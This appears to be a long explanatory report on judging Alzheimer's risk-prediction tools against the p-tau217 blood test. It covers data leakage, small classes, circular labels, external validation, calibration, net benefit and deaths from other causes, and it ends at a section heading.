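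The preprint *Prognostic performance across Alzheimer's biomarkers, multi-modal physiological measures, and clinical history* compared predictors in people aged 65 and over without symptoms, using data from trials, research cohorts and the UK Biobank. In the A4 trial and its companion study, demographics, APOE and risk factors, including modifiable ones, predicted impairment with an AUC of about 0.62. The best AUC with p-tau217 was 0.70. Amyloid PET raised the AUC for an Alzheimer's diagnosis from 0.56 to 0.64 at most, and spinal-fluid markers raised it from 0.63 to 0.75.

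None of these gains was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that biomarkers offer limited advantage in this group. But the study could easily have missed a real gain, because some analyses had as few as 31 cases and the confidence intervals for the two p-tau217 figures ran from 0.51 to 0.72 and from 0.61 to 0.79. Brain imaging in the UK Biobank gave the biggest average improvement, 0.14, but only about 0.2% of those participants received a diagnosis, so the estimate is based on very few cases.

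Evidence from larger samples is more favourable to the blood test. In *The prognostic value of blood-based p-tau217 levels on progression to clinical impairment*, an early version of the pooled study of six cohorts, Buckley, Townsend and colleagues (2026) found a hazard ratio of 1.38 for higher p-tau217. The ratio was still 1.30 when the model also included amyloid PET, so the blood test provided some information that the scan did not.

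Mass General Brigham's *Blood-Based Test Can Predict Risk of Developing Symptoms of Alzheimer's* says the published study puts the ten-year risk of impairment at 78% for people with very high p-tau217 levels. The early version put it at 61%. The estimate is a weak basis for advising anyone because it changed so much between versions and few participants had ten years of follow-up. For people with p-tau217 just above average, the Alzheimer's Association (2026) reports a risk of 15% over five years and 45% over ten.

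Researchers have also used the test to estimate when symptoms will start. Practical Neurology's *Plasma p-tau217 Clock Models Estimate Time to Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease* (2026) describes models that predicted the age of onset from one blood sample, with a median error of three to four years in two cohorts.

An imaging-genetics model for healthy people would have to improve on these results. The closest recent attempt at combining many measures comes from PREVENT-AD, a Canadian cohort of people with a family history of Alzheimer's. *Prediction of mild cognitive impairment progression using time-sensitive multimodal biomarkers* (Gallego-Rudolf, Wiesman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 102 cognitively unimpaired members of the cohort who were followed for an average of 5.9 years, 31 of whom developed MCI. The study used MRI, blood markers, amyloid and tau PET, and magnetoencephalography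 (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that active nerve cells produce.

The combined models predicted MCI more accurately than demographic and genetic factors alone. Strong alpha rhythms (slow brain waves) on MEG predicted a higher risk in the near term, but this link weakened with time. Amyloid became a stronger predictor as the years passed, while the blood markers and tau in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, predicted risk about equally throughout. A tool for two-year forecasts may therefore need different inputs from one for ten-year forecasts.

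For a buyer, the study's main weakness is its baseline of demographics and genes, which is easier to beat than p-tau217. Comparing the full set of scans with the blood test alone would be more useful. *Plasma p-tau217 identifies cognitively normal older adults who will develop cognitive impairment* (2025) had already examined p-tau217 in 215 members of the same cohort. With only 31 people developing MCI, a model with many inputs can also fit the quirks of the sample. Few clinics have an MEG machine.

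### The Mayo Clinic model as a benchmark

Clifford Jack's group at the Mayo Clinic built a conventional statistical model that estimates risk from age, sex, APOE genotype and the amyloid level on a PET scan. Its simplicity makes it a good benchmark for AI tools. If software that analyzes a whole brain scan and thousands of genetic variants cannot predict risk better than this model, a clinic has little reason to buy it.

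The data come from the Mayo Clinic Study of Aging, which recruits residents of Olmsted County, Minnesota. HealthDay's *MCI, Dementia Risks Up With Increasing Biological Severity of Alzheimer Disease* (2025) describes 5,158 cognitively unimpaired participants and 700 with MCI, all at least 50 when they enrolled. The researchers used a hidden Markov model to estimate how likely people are to move from normal thinking to MCI, dementia or death. This method assumes that occasional examinations reveal each person's true condition imperfectly.

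The group could also use medical records to follow people who left the study. According to the Mayo Clinic, dementia was twice as common among those who dropped out as among those who stayed. Most imaging-genetics models are trained on volunteers who keep attending research visits, so they may underestimate the risk for everyone else.

Age has the largest effect on ten-year risk. Hu estimates that a woman with APOE e4 and high amyloid has a ten-year risk of 4% at age 65, 29% at 75 and 58% at 85. Amyloid matters more than age for lifetime risk. For a 65-year-old woman with e4, the lifetime risk is 41% with low amyloid, 61% with moderate and 76% with high. Hu does not specify whether these risks refer to MCI or dementia, so they are not directly comparable with the lifetime risks of MCI that HealthDay gives for 75-year-olds with e4.

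| Amyloid level (Centiloids) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56.2% | 68.9% |
| 25 | 60.2% | 71.3% |
| 50 | 71.0% | 77.6% |
| 75 | 75.2% | 81.2% |
| 100 | 76.5% | 83.8% |

A 75-year-old with e4 and almost no amyloid is still more likely than not to develop MCI, which has many causes besides Alzheimer's disease. Going from almost no amyloid to a level typical of Alzheimer's dementia raises the risk by about 20 percentage points for men and 15 for women. Although Hu found that men had a somewhat higher risk on average, the estimates of total risk are higher for women, probably because they live longer and so have more years in which to become impaired.

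The strong effect of age can also make a weak tool look good. In a test group aged 55 to 90, a network can rank people well by detecting signs of age in their scans, even if it detects nothing about Alzheimer's disease. A buyer should ask for the AUC within narrow age bands, or for the gain over a model that includes age.

The Mayo model needs a PET scan, which limits its everyday use. The Mayo group may replace the scan with a blood marker in future versions, which would give AI developers a cheaper model to outperform.

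### The "four times more accurate" claim for FINGERS-7B

A claim of improvement is hard to judge without its metric and baseline. In April 2026 a team centred at MIT released FINGERS-7B, a seven-billion-parameter AI model for predicting and preventing Alzheimer's. It learns from genetic, molecular, lifestyle and clinical data, but not brain scans. MIT's Picower Institute announced "4× more accurate preclinical diagnosis" than "prior art", without naming the accuracy measure or the method used for comparison.

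The conference abstract of *FINGERS-7B*, by Gollwitzer, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues, reports an AUC of 0.92 for detecting preclinical Alzheimer's, compared with about 0.68 to 0.76 for established methods of analysing gut bacteria. Since 0.92 is not four times any of these, the fourfold claim most likely refers to the distance from a perfect score, which shrinks from 0.32 for the weakest method to 0.08. Compared with the strongest method, the distance shrinks threefold.

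Memory clinics do not use gut-bacteria analysis to find Alzheimer's disease, so the claim does not bear on the choice between FINGERS-7B and p-tau217. The same abstract makes a more relevant comparison, describing the model as "matching leading proteomic biomarkers", meaning protein measurements. That is a respectable result, but clinics do not yet have a reason to replace a protein test with a model that only equals it.

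The Picower Institute also announced that the model was 130% better at identifying people who respond to lifestyle programmes. This figure probably comes from the abstract, which reports that thinking improved 2.3 times as much (130% more) in the people the model expected to benefit most. The team has published the model's weights and code, so other researchers can run it alongside p-tau217 on their own cohorts.

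### What genes add beyond APOE

Polygenic scores carry information that APOE does not, but the effect is small. In *Predicting accumulation and age at onset of amyloid-β from genetic risk*, O'Brien, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied 2,175 people with at least two amyloid PET scans. They left out the whole chromosome that carries APOE and adjusted for each person's number of e4 copies, so any remaining effect had to come from other genes.

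About one person in six has a genetic risk score at least one standard deviation (a measure of spread) above average. Each standard deviation of higher risk raised the odds of accumulating amyloid by 16% and brought forward the age at which amyloid crossed 20 Centiloids by 1.3 years. Each standard deviation on a second score, for genes that seem to protect people at high risk, delayed that age by 0.9 years, but this score did not predict who would accumulate amyloid.

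Odds that rise by 16% per standard deviation correspond to an AUC of only about 0.54, slightly better than chance. Even this may be too high, because the team chose the variants that best explained amyloid in the same people it then tested the scores on. New scores that the team built from its own amyloid data did not predict either outcome, probably because 2,175 people are too few to detect many tiny genetic effects.

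Genes add less to risk prediction once a doctor has a blood test or scan, because much of their effect on risk works through amyloid and tau, which these tests measure directly. In the Swedish cohorts, APOE e4 still had a very large hazard ratio for Alzheimer's dementia (5.62) in the full model, but adding it to memory tests and p-tau217 raised the C-index by only 0.01 because those tests already ranked most pairs of people correctly. For MCI, APOE did not improve the predictions at all. Neither Rivera Sánchez's team nor O'Brien's tested whether a polygenic score adds anything to p-tau217, but the gain would probably be smaller than APOE's because the score has a much smaller effect on risk.

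Unlike the other tests, a genetic test needs only one sample, which can be taken at any age. At 50, when most people's blood tests and scans are normal, a genetic score might help decide when to begin regular blood testing. A developer could study this by comparing how many people with early amyloid are found when the score sets the starting age with how many are found when everyone starts at the same age.

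### Why genetic predictions travel badly between populations

O'Brien and colleagues included only people of European ancestry, who are also the main participants in most of the large studies that supply the weights for polygenic scores. The scores are less accurate in other groups, partly because genetic studies mostly find markers that sit close to the causal variant and are inherited with it. Which markers are inherited with which variants differs between populations, so a marker that reliably tracks a harmful variant in Europeans may not track it in people of West African ancestry. Some variants are also common in one population and rare in another, so a study of Europeans will miss those that Europeans seldom carry.

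Average scores can also differ between populations, even when the disease is equally common. If a tool defines "high risk" as the top 15% of scores among Europeans, it may put far more or far fewer people from another group into that category. Adjusting the scores so that the averages match stops the tool from flagging too many people in one group, but it does not restore the lost accuracy.

APOE differs because laboratories measure the e4 variant itself, but the variant's effect on risk still varies with ancestry. The effect is generally strongest in people of East Asian ancestry, and weaker in people of African and Hispanic ancestry than in Europeans. One explanation is that nearby DNA, which differs by ancestry, affects how active the gene is. For example, e4 might double the risk in the population used to train a tool but raise it by only 40% in another. The tool would then report a 20%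 risk for a carrier in the second population whose true risk is 14%, up from 10% without e4.

Blood tests may also work less well in some racial and ethnic groups. *Plasma Phosphorylated Tau 217 and Incident Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia* (Shadyab et al., 2026) found that p-tau217 in cognitively unimpaired older women predicted MCI or dementia up to 25 years later, but it did not predict MCI in Black women. The Swedish team had no data on ethnicity and could not check for such differences. A manufacturer that wants to sell a tool for a mixed population would need to study enough people from each group to measure the tool's accuracy and its gain over p-tau217 in that group, or limit the intended use to the groups it has studied.

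## Checking a published model for hidden errors

Comparing an AI model with p-tau217 makes sense only if the model's own results are sound. Many papers report that a model recognises the stage of Alzheimer's disease with more than 95% accuracy, and some of these figures come from mistakes in the testing. A reader can often find the mistakes in the methods section and the results tables by asking five questions in order:

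1. How did the researchers divide people between the training data and the test data?
2. How many people are in the smallest class, meaning the smallest of the groups the model sorts people into?
3. Did doctors assign the labels using the same measurements that the model reads?
4. Did anyone test the model outside the cohort that supplied its training data?
5. Does the model predict a future event, or does it sort people by their present stage?

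R-GenIMA is a useful example because Zhao and colleagues published detailed tables. These include the model's accuracy, which is the share of test cases for which it chose the correct one of four stage labels.

| Data used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Genes alone | about 81% |
| Scans and genes | 95.6% |
| Scans and genes, plus extra gene-only records | 99.0% |

### Dividing people between training and test data

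Developers train a model on one part of their data and test it on the rest, which stands in for future patients. Data leakage means that information from the test part reaches the model during training, which makes the score too high. In brain imaging, a common cause is dividing the data by slice instead of by person:

1. An MRI scan is a stack of flat images, and many networks read one slice at a time. A few hundred scans become thousands of slices.
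2. The researchers pool all the slices and assign them at random to training or testing. One person's 40th slice may go into training and the 41st into testing, although the two look almost the same.
3. During training, the network learns what each person's brain looks like, along with incidental details such as head position and scanner noise, and which label goes with it.
4. During testing, the network receives other slices of the same brains, matches them to the ones it has seen and repeats the labels.
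5. The score is high, but the network may have learned little about the disease. It has no stored label for a new patient.

*Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of splitting MRI slices between training and test data, using the same three networks and ADNI scans of 100 people with Alzheimer's and 100 healthy people. The networks were 66 to 70% accurate when all of a person's slices were kept in either the training or the test data. Accuracy rose to between 95 and 97% when the slices were divided at random, and the paper reports an average gain of 29 points.

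They also gave random labels to 200 people from OASIS, another public collection of scans, so that there was no real pattern to learn. Accuracy was about 50%, the level expected by chance, when they divided the data by person, but about 96% when they divided it by slice. The distortion was greatest in small samples. With 34 people, accuracy was 54 to 57% when dividing by person and about 99% when dividing by slice. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks fitted the training data too closely, so a better-trained network might show a smaller gap.

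Leakage can also affect networks that read whole scans. Researchers may make altered copies of each image before dividing the data, so copies of one image end up in both the training and test sets. They may pick the most informative genetic variants using data that includes the test cases. Or they may adjust the model until the test score looks good, which turns the test data into training data.

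*Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies to find out how common leakage is and graded each one's risk. Studies received a low-risk grade only if they explicitly confirmed that no person's data appeared in both the training and test sets. Most studies with a moderate-risk grade described their methods unclearly.

| Risk of leakage | Studies | Mean accuracy | Tested on an independent dataset |
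|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27 | 78.5% | 5 |
| Moderate | 11 | 91.3% | 2 |
| High | 6 | 97.1% | 0 |

Leakage may not explain the whole difference, because the studies did different tasks, and telling dementia from normal thinking is easier than telling four stages apart. The review also reports that the share of high-risk studies fell from two thirds in 2016–2019 to about a tenth in 2022–2023. But the earlier period had only three studies, and the review includes just one from 2024.

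The problem still occurs. Deenadayalan, Shantharajah and Ramu (October 2026), in *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification*, reported 95.9% accuracy on a public collection of 6,400 slices. The collection has no participant identifiers, so they could not keep each person's slices together, and they describe the figure as an upper bound. They found that 91% of the test slices had a near-copy in the training data. They compared images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, at which different people's brains may also look alike, so some of these matches may not come from the same person. When they retrained the model from three random starting points, they got accuracies between 29 and 53%, a discrepancy they have not yet explained. Other teams have reported accuracies as high as 99.4% on the same collection.

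### What R-GenIMA's methods leave unclear

Zhao and colleagues used data from 1,998 ADNI participants. They count each person once, at one stage, which suggests one visit per person. But they do not say how they handled repeat visits or whether they split the data by person.

The team also made many copies of each genetic record by shuffling the order of its 105 genes, to teach the model that the order has no meaning. This expanded the data to 50,000 training samples and 10,000 test samples. The paper's description does not make clear whether the team split people into training and test sets before or after shuffling. Splitting first would prevent the copies from causing leakage, but shuffling first could put copies of one person's record in both sets. Such a leak could greatly inflate the test results, because a set of 1,079 variants is close to unique to each person and shuffling does not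 change it.

A leak could also have come through the scans. The team first trained the part of the model that reads images to recognise the four stages, then kept that part unchanged while training the language model on top. If someone in the final test group had been in the first round of training, the model would already have learned from that person's scan and label. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether they used the same split between training and test groups in both rounds.

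The figure that most needs explaining is the 81% from genes alone. From people's genetic variants, one language model correctly identified 87% of those with normal cognition and 81% of those with MCI. Answering "MCI" every time would have been right for just over half of the test cases. Because genes never change, a model that reads nothing else receives the same input from a person at 60 with normal thinking, at 72 with MCI and at 78 with dementia, so it cannot be right at all three ages. Genes can make some stages more likely than others, but the known effects are too weak to sort people this well. Even APOE e4 is absent in about 40% of people with Alzheimer's.

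Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to large language models' ability to find complex patterns that simpler methods miss. A simple network given the same variants reached only 39%, and BERT, an older and smaller language model, reached 67%. These lower scores fit their explanation, but the difference could also reflect memorisation, because larger models memorise more easily.

Another possible explanation is that ADNI recruited people in waves. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensively stratifying MCIs into distinct risk subtypes*, list two kinds of genotyping chip in its data. Zhao and colleagues write that they removed a variant only if more than 95% of its values were missing, and filled the remaining gaps with an average. They may have meant 5%, a more usual limit. If the limit was 95%, a variant that only one chip measured would have the same filled-in value for everyone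 tested on the other chip. These values could indicate which wave a person joined in, and if some waves had more people at a particular stage, the model could predict the stage without learning any biology.

The model may also have relied on brain differences unrelated to Alzheimer's. At every stage from subjective concerns to Alzheimer's, it gave most weight to parts of the cerebellum, insula, thalamus and auditory cortex. The hippocampus, which shrinks early in the disease, was not among the main regions for any stage. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model detects wider changes, and they cite studies that link the listed regions to early Alzheimer's.

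None of this proves leakage. Because Zhao and colleagues have published their code, other researchers with access to ADNI could check for it by splitting the data by person before any shuffling and rerunning the test. They could also train the model on random labels, as Yagis and colleagues did, and see whether it still scores well.

### Counting the smallest class

High overall accuracy can hide poor results in a small class. Recall, the share of people in a class whom the model correctly identifies, measures performance on each class separately. Zhao and colleagues report that R-GenIMA's recall for subjective memory concerns was 83.33% with scans and genes, and 94.12% after they added the gene-only records. Their results tables do not give the number of people tested, but the recalls for all four classes and the overall accuracies fit a test group of 407 cases, with a different mix of classes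 for each of the two results.

| Class | Test cases behind the 95.6% result | Test cases behind the 99.0% result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cognition | 126 | 115 |
| Subjective memory concerns | 6 | 17 |
| MCI | 217 | 224 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 58 | 51 |

The recall of 83.33% therefore means that R-GenIMA correctly identified five of six people, and 94.12% means 16 of 17. Because the groups are so small, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 36% to nearly 100% for the smaller group and from about 71% to nearly 100% for the larger. If R-GenIMA had mislabelled all six people in the smaller group, its overall accuracy would still have been 94.3%.

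The groups are also surprisingly small. Of the 1,998 participants, 100 have subjective memory concerns, so a random sample of 407 would include about 20 of them. Zhao and colleagues do not explain how they chose the test cases.

The change in the groups weakens several of the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the extra genetic data raised accuracy from 95.6% to 99.0%, but they measured the two figures on different sets of people. They also report that reading the brain region by region works better than reading it whole, because accuracy was 95.6% for R-GenIMA and 93.6% for a similar whole-brain model. But in their table of recalls for subjective memory concerns, R-GenIMA's result fits the group of six and the whole-brain model's fits the group of 17. A simpler model, which joined separate image and gene networks at the end, appears to have had the same test group as R-GenIMA.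 It labelled 387 of the 407 cases correctly, and R-GenIMA labelled 389.

Small classes are a problem in other work too. Deenadayalan and colleagues' model found every case of moderate dementia in its test data, but that class had only nine images, which the team warns is too few to support a claim of reliable detection.

### Circular labels

A label is circular if doctors assigned it using the same measurements that the model takes as input. For example, doctors may diagnose MCI partly because a memory score is below a cut-off. A model given that score can then be nearly perfect just by reproducing the cut-off, which gives the doctor no new information. The same happens if a model uses an amyloid PET scan to predict a diagnosis that was based on amyloid PET. This is especially worth checking when a model's inputs include "clinical data", which often contain cognitive scores.

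R-GenIMA does not have this problem, because ADNI's clinicians did not use scans or genes to assign the stages.

However, these definitions make the recall of 16 out of 17 for people with subjective memory concerns hard to believe. These people differ from people with normal cognition mainly in saying that they are worried about their memory. Zhao and colleagues note that changes in brain structure at this stage may be minimal and vary widely between people. Such high recall from a scan and a genome would mean that these people's brains or genes are far more distinctive than other research suggests. Otherwise, the model may have picked up something else, such as the recruitment wave.

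### Results in another cohort

Zhao and colleagues tested R-GenIMA only on ADNI participants, which they list as the study's most fundamental limitation. ADNI's volunteers are mostly white and well educated, so the results may not hold for other groups. The team says tests in independent cohorts will be essential.

They also point out that a fixed list of 105 genes cannot reveal new risk genes, that their brain atlas may not match the boundaries of the disease, and that a clinical version would have to work on different scanners. They do not list how they divided the data as a limitation.

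In what the paper calls an "external validation step", the team found that known risk genes were more common than expected among the nine genes that most influenced the model (p = 0.027). This analysis did not test the model on new people, and all nine genes came from the list of 105, which the team had chosen based on earlier Alzheimer's research.

Models usually perform worse when researchers test them on data from elsewhere. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable machine learning framework with data-informed imaging biomarkers*, built a model on ADNI and tested it on an independent cohort. Sharshar, Ashraf and colleagues (2026), in *Not Only Grey Matter*, developed OmniBrain, which combines MRI scans, clinical data and gene expression data, and tested it on ADNI using MRI scans alone. Deenadayalan and colleagues tested their model on OASIS.

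| Model and task | Measure | Original data | Other cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, Alzheimer's or not | AUC | 0.969 | 0.871 |
| Kang and colleagues, MCI to dementia | AUC | 0.750 | 0.666 |
| Sharshar and colleagues, classifying Alzheimer's | Accuracy | 92.2% | 70.4% |
| Deenadayalan and colleagues, four stages | Accuracy | 95.9% | 71.2% |

The new cohort explains only part of each drop in performance. Kang and colleagues compared people with Alzheimer's against healthy volunteers in ADNI, but against people with subjective cognitive decline in the other cohort, which may be harder. OmniBrain ran without its genetic and clinical inputs. Leakage in the original test probably accounts for part of the drop in Deenadayalan and colleagues' results. A well-designed external validation removes such differences, so a drop in performance has fewer possible causes.

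### Present stage or future dementia

Kang and colleagues' results also show that prediction is harder than diagnosis. In both cohorts, the AUC was about 0.2 lower for predicting which people with MCI would develop dementia than for recognising Alzheimer's. R-GenIMA attempts only diagnosis.

BigFirst, the model that Shang and colleagues built, is closer to a forecasting tool. It uses an MRI scan, two PET scans (one for amyloid and one for the brain's sugar use) and about 360,000 genetic variants. The team trained it to distinguish 131 healthy people from 100 people with Alzheimer's, and it was 93% accurate, compared with 90% without the genetic data. It then sorted 417 people with MCI into a low-risk group of 86 and a high-risk group of 331. The method assumes that people with MCI whose data resemble those of Alzheimer's patients are more likely to develop dementia. The training data did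 not show who later developed dementia, so only follow-up can test this assumption.

Most of the paper's evidence describes how the groups differed at the start. People in the high-risk group had more brain shrinkage, and their brains used less sugar in several regions, but this evidence is circular because BigFirst used those measurements to form the groups. High-risk people also had worse memory, language and executive function (planning and attention), which the model did not use, so they were already more impaired. They were also older.

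The groups did not differ significantly in amyloid on PET, in blood p-tau181 (a relative of p-tau217) or in APOE genotype, although amyloid levels in the spinal fluid did differ. This is surprising if the high-risk group is heading for Alzheimer's disease. Shang and colleagues suggest that amyloid may already be high in all people with MCI, and that APOE made no difference because most of the patients carried the risk variant. But their table appears to show only 182 carriers among the 417 patients. BigFirst may mainly be detecting brain shrinkage, which has many causes.

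There is little direct evidence on outcomes. Shang and colleagues compare the groups with a record of who developed Alzheimer's within two years and describe the agreement as high, but they give the results in a chart without stating rates in the text. Over the same two years, average test scores worsened faster in the high-risk group, while some scores in the low-risk group improved at first. Older people with poorer memory tend to decline faster anyway, so these trends do not show that BigFirst adds anything to age and a memory test.

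Shang and colleagues acknowledge that some low-risk people progress, that some high-risk people stay stable, and that BigFirst does not give each patient a probability. They intend it to help choose people for trials, so a sponsor would need to know how many people in each group developed dementia, and whether the difference remained after adjusting for age and starting memory scores. Since BigFirst classified 79% of the participants as high-risk, it would exclude only about one volunteer in five.

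## Validating the model in people it has not seen

Zhao and colleagues tested R-GenIMA only on ADNI participants, and Shang and colleagues gave little direct evidence of how many of BigFirst's high-risk patients developed dementia. External validation, which tests a finished model, unchanged, on people from places or periods not used to build it, would fill both gaps. For a tool meant for people without symptoms, this involves following thousands of them for years.

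Few developers of Alzheimer's models have tested them in a different cohort. *Multimodal AI for Alzheimer Disease Diagnosis* (Yu, Mulholland and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies, most of them of models that combine different kinds of data. Its tables label 18 as externally validated, which is generous. Three of the 18 used only another phase of ADNI, one used a held-out part of its own cohort, and five tested speech models on Greek recordings. The remaining nine tested models that use scans or clinical data in a different cohort. Two models that used MRI scans and genetic variants to predict which people with MCI would develop dementia were tested only within ADNI.

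The reporting was also poor. Yu and colleagues assessed the studies with QUADAS-2, a standard tool for diagnostic research, and judged 40 of the 66 to have a high risk of bias in how they chose participants. In 56, they could not tell how long had passed between the test and the diagnosis, or what had happened to each participant. They estimate that the AUC is typically 0.05 to 0.15 higher in internal testing than in external validation. The models that predicted dementia in people with MCI in ADNI had an average AUC of 0.92, so a buyer might expect an AUC between 0.77 and 0.87 elsewhere.

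A larger review, *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* (Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues, 2026), found an even lower rate, with only about 4% of 278 studies testing a model on a truly independent cohort. External validation appears more common in other areas of brain imaging, where *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026) found it reported in 69 of 91 studies. The reviews chose their studies differently, but part of the gap is probably real, because a forecast of dementia takes years to check, while a radiologist can confirm a tumour or a bleed straight away.

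### The steps of a validation study

Risk disclosure, which means giving healthy people aged 60 to 80 an estimate of their five-year dementia risk, is the most demanding intended use. A validation study for it would have seven steps.

1. Freeze the model. The developer fixes the network's weights, the list of genetic variants, the software that prepares the scans and the rule for handling a missing input, then deposits a copy with someone outside the company. Changing any of these later produces a new model, which needs its own test.
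2. Recruit the intended population. General practices invite everyone eligible, instead of waiting for volunteers to answer an advertisement. Staff test each person's memory and thinking at the start, so that nobody who already has MCI enters the study. People with diabetes, depression or a past stroke take part if the label will cover them.
3. Fix the outcome and the time horizon. The protocol defines MCI and dementia and sets the period at five years. The clinicians who decide whether someone has reached the outcome must not see the scan, the genotype or the tool's estimate, because seeing them would make the labels circular.
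4. Set the thresholds in advance. If the tool will sort people into risk groups, the developer states the cut-offs, and the reasons for them, before anyone knows the outcomes. A cut-off chosen afterwards will fit the accidents of the sample.
5. Follow everyone up. Staff examine participants every year and search the medical records of those who stop attending, since dementia was twice as common among people who dropped out of the Mayo Clinic study. They also record deaths, and any treatment that could change the outcome.
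6. Analyse the results. The statisticians measure discrimination, calibration and net benefit, for the whole group and for each important subgroup. They compare the tool with a simple model that uses age, a memory test and p-tau217 in the same people. They also count the scans that the software could not process.
7. Report everything, including the people who dropped out and the analyses that went badly.

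Recruitment might take two years, so a developer who froze a model in early 2027 would have results around 2034. By then the company will probably want to sell a newer model. The study can still be useful if its organisers store the original scans and genetic data, because they could then run any later model on them and score it within weeks. They would have to keep the outcomes secret from developers, because a model tuned on the outcomes would no longer face an independent test.

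### Calibration: whether a 20% risk means 20%

Calibration matters more for risk disclosure than for any other use, because a person who receives a risk estimate needs the number to be right. Suppose a study has 3,000 participants, of whom 150 (5%) develop MCI or dementia within five years. To check calibration, the statisticians group the participants by the risk the tool predicted at the start and count how many in each group developed either condition.

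| Predicted risk | People | Average predicted risk | Expected cases | Observed cases | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 1,500 | 2% | 30 | 24 | 1.6% |
| 3% to 10% | 900 | 5% | 45 | 36 | 4% |
| 10% to 25% | 450 | 16% | 72 | 45 | 10% |
| 25% or more | 150 | 40% | 60 | 45 | 30% |
| Total | 3,000 | 6.9% | 207 | 150 | 5% |

The tool ranks people well, because observed risk rises steeply from each group to the next. But it overestimates risk, predicting 207 cases when only 150 occur. A woman told her risk is 40% has a true risk nearer 30%. The AUC does not reflect this error because it measures only ranking.

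Grouping people by predicted risk is a simplification. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline on reporting prediction models, recommends plotting observed risk against predicted risk with a smooth curve fitted to the individual data. A perfectly calibrated tool gives a diagonal line. The observed percentages are also less certain than they look. The top group had 45 cases among 150 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 38%. The 40% prediction is therefore probably too high, but the study cannot establish by how much.

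This kind of overprediction is expected when a model is trained on a research cohort, where Alzheimer's is far more common than in general practice. Developers can also cause it. When few people in the training data have the outcome, some teams add copies of those cases to balance the classes. The network then learns that the outcome is common and overestimates everyone's risk, unless the team corrects the probabilities afterwards. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging prediction studies, includes a check for that correction.

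A developer can often correct poor calibration by adjusting the predictions to the level of risk in the new population, without retraining the network. The adjustment is fitted to the people whose data were used to make it, so the developer should then test the adjusted model in other people.

### Net benefit: whether using the tool leads to better decisions

Calibration and the AUC describe predictions. A clinic also needs to know whether acting on them does more good than harm, and it can estimate this with a method called decision-curve analysis. The clinic first chooses a threshold probability, p, the risk at which it would act, for example by offering yearly memory checks. Choosing 10% implies that finding one future case is worth nine false alarms. The net benefit is then:

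Net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here n is the number of people tested, and the last term converts false alarms into the same units as cases found. In the example of 3,000 people, the tool flags the 600 whose predicted risk is 10% or more. Of these, 90 develop MCI or dementia and 510 do not. The calculation runs as follows:

- True positives: 90 ÷ 3,000 = 0.030
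- False positives: 510 ÷ 3,000 = 0.170
- Weight for each false positive: 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111
- Net benefit: 0.030 − 0.170 × 0.111 = 0.011

This equals about 11 per 1,000 people tested, so using the tool is worth as much as finding about 11 future cases per 1,000 with no false alarms. The figure means little until the clinic compares it with the alternatives, which always include flagging everyone and flagging no one. For example, a simple model based on age, a memory test and p-tau217 might flag 540 of the same people.

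| Policy at a 10% threshold | True positives | False positives | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everyone | 150 | 2,850 | −55.6 |
| Simple model | 81 | 459 | 10.0 |
| Imaging-genetics tool | 90 | 510 | 11.1 |

The imaging-genetics tool finds nine more future cases but raises 51 more false alarms. Its advantage is equivalent to finding 1.1 extra cases per 1,000 people, so a clinic would have to scan and genotype about 900 people to gain the equivalent of one extra case. The formula leaves out the cost of the scans, which the clinic would need to weigh separately.

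Analysts usually repeat the calculation over a range of thresholds and plot the results, because clinics and patients differ in how many false alarms they will accept. Poor calibration lowers the resulting curve. The tool in the example overstates risk, so at a threshold of 15% it would flag many people whose true risk is about 10%, which is too low for the clinic to want them flagged.

The method is also harder to apply to risk disclosure, because a threshold makes sense only if a doctor would act differently above it. In trial selection, the action is a confirmatory scan, and a sponsor can work out how many unnecessary scans it will tolerate. For healthy people, the result does not yet change a doctor's treatment or advice, so a manufacturer would have to name an action, such as yearly memory checks or legal planning, and justify the threshold for it before claiming any net benefit.

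### Deaths from other causes

Many people in their eighties die without developing dementia. Statisticians call death from another cause a competing event because it prevents the event under study. The Kaplan–Meier method, the most common way to estimate risk over time, was not designed for competing events. If the analyst treats people who die as having left the study, the method assumes that they still had the same chance of developing dementia as those who remained.

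Suppose that, in a group of 1,000 people aged about 80, 4% develop dementia each year and 6% die without it. In the first year 40 develop dementia and 60 die, leaving 900. In the second year 36 of those 900 develop dementia and 54 die. After ten years about 260 have developed dementia, 390 have died without it and 350 remain alive and free of it. The true ten-year risk is therefore 26%. The Kaplan–Meier method gives 34%, which would be the risk if nobody died without dementia.

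The error is small in younger people and over short periods. The table adds a group aged about 65, assuming that 0.3% develop dementia and 1% die each year.

| Age and period | Estimated risk if deaths are ignored | Risk with deaths counted |
|---|---|---|
| About 65, five years | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| About 65, ten years | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| About 80, five years | 18.5% | 16.4% |
| About 80, ten years | 33.5% | 26.1% |

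The usual remedy is the cumulative incidence function, which multiplies each year's rate of new dementia by the share of people still alive and free of it, then adds up the results. The Mayo Clinic model achieves the same thing by estimating the chance of death alongside the chance of MCI and dementia.

A validation study can easily miss a developer's failure to account for deaths when building the model. If the statisticians also ignore deaths when calculating the observed risk, the predicted and observed risks will agree and the calibration plot will look excellent, but both risks will be too high. Readers should therefore check that the observed risks are cumulative incidences that account for deaths.

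When a model counts deaths correctly, an 82-year-old with severe heart failure may get a lower dementia risk estimate than a healthy neighbour with an identical brain scan, because he is less likely to live long enough to develop dementia. Doctors may need to explain that this estimate is right for planning care but should not reassure him about his brain.

### How many people the study needs

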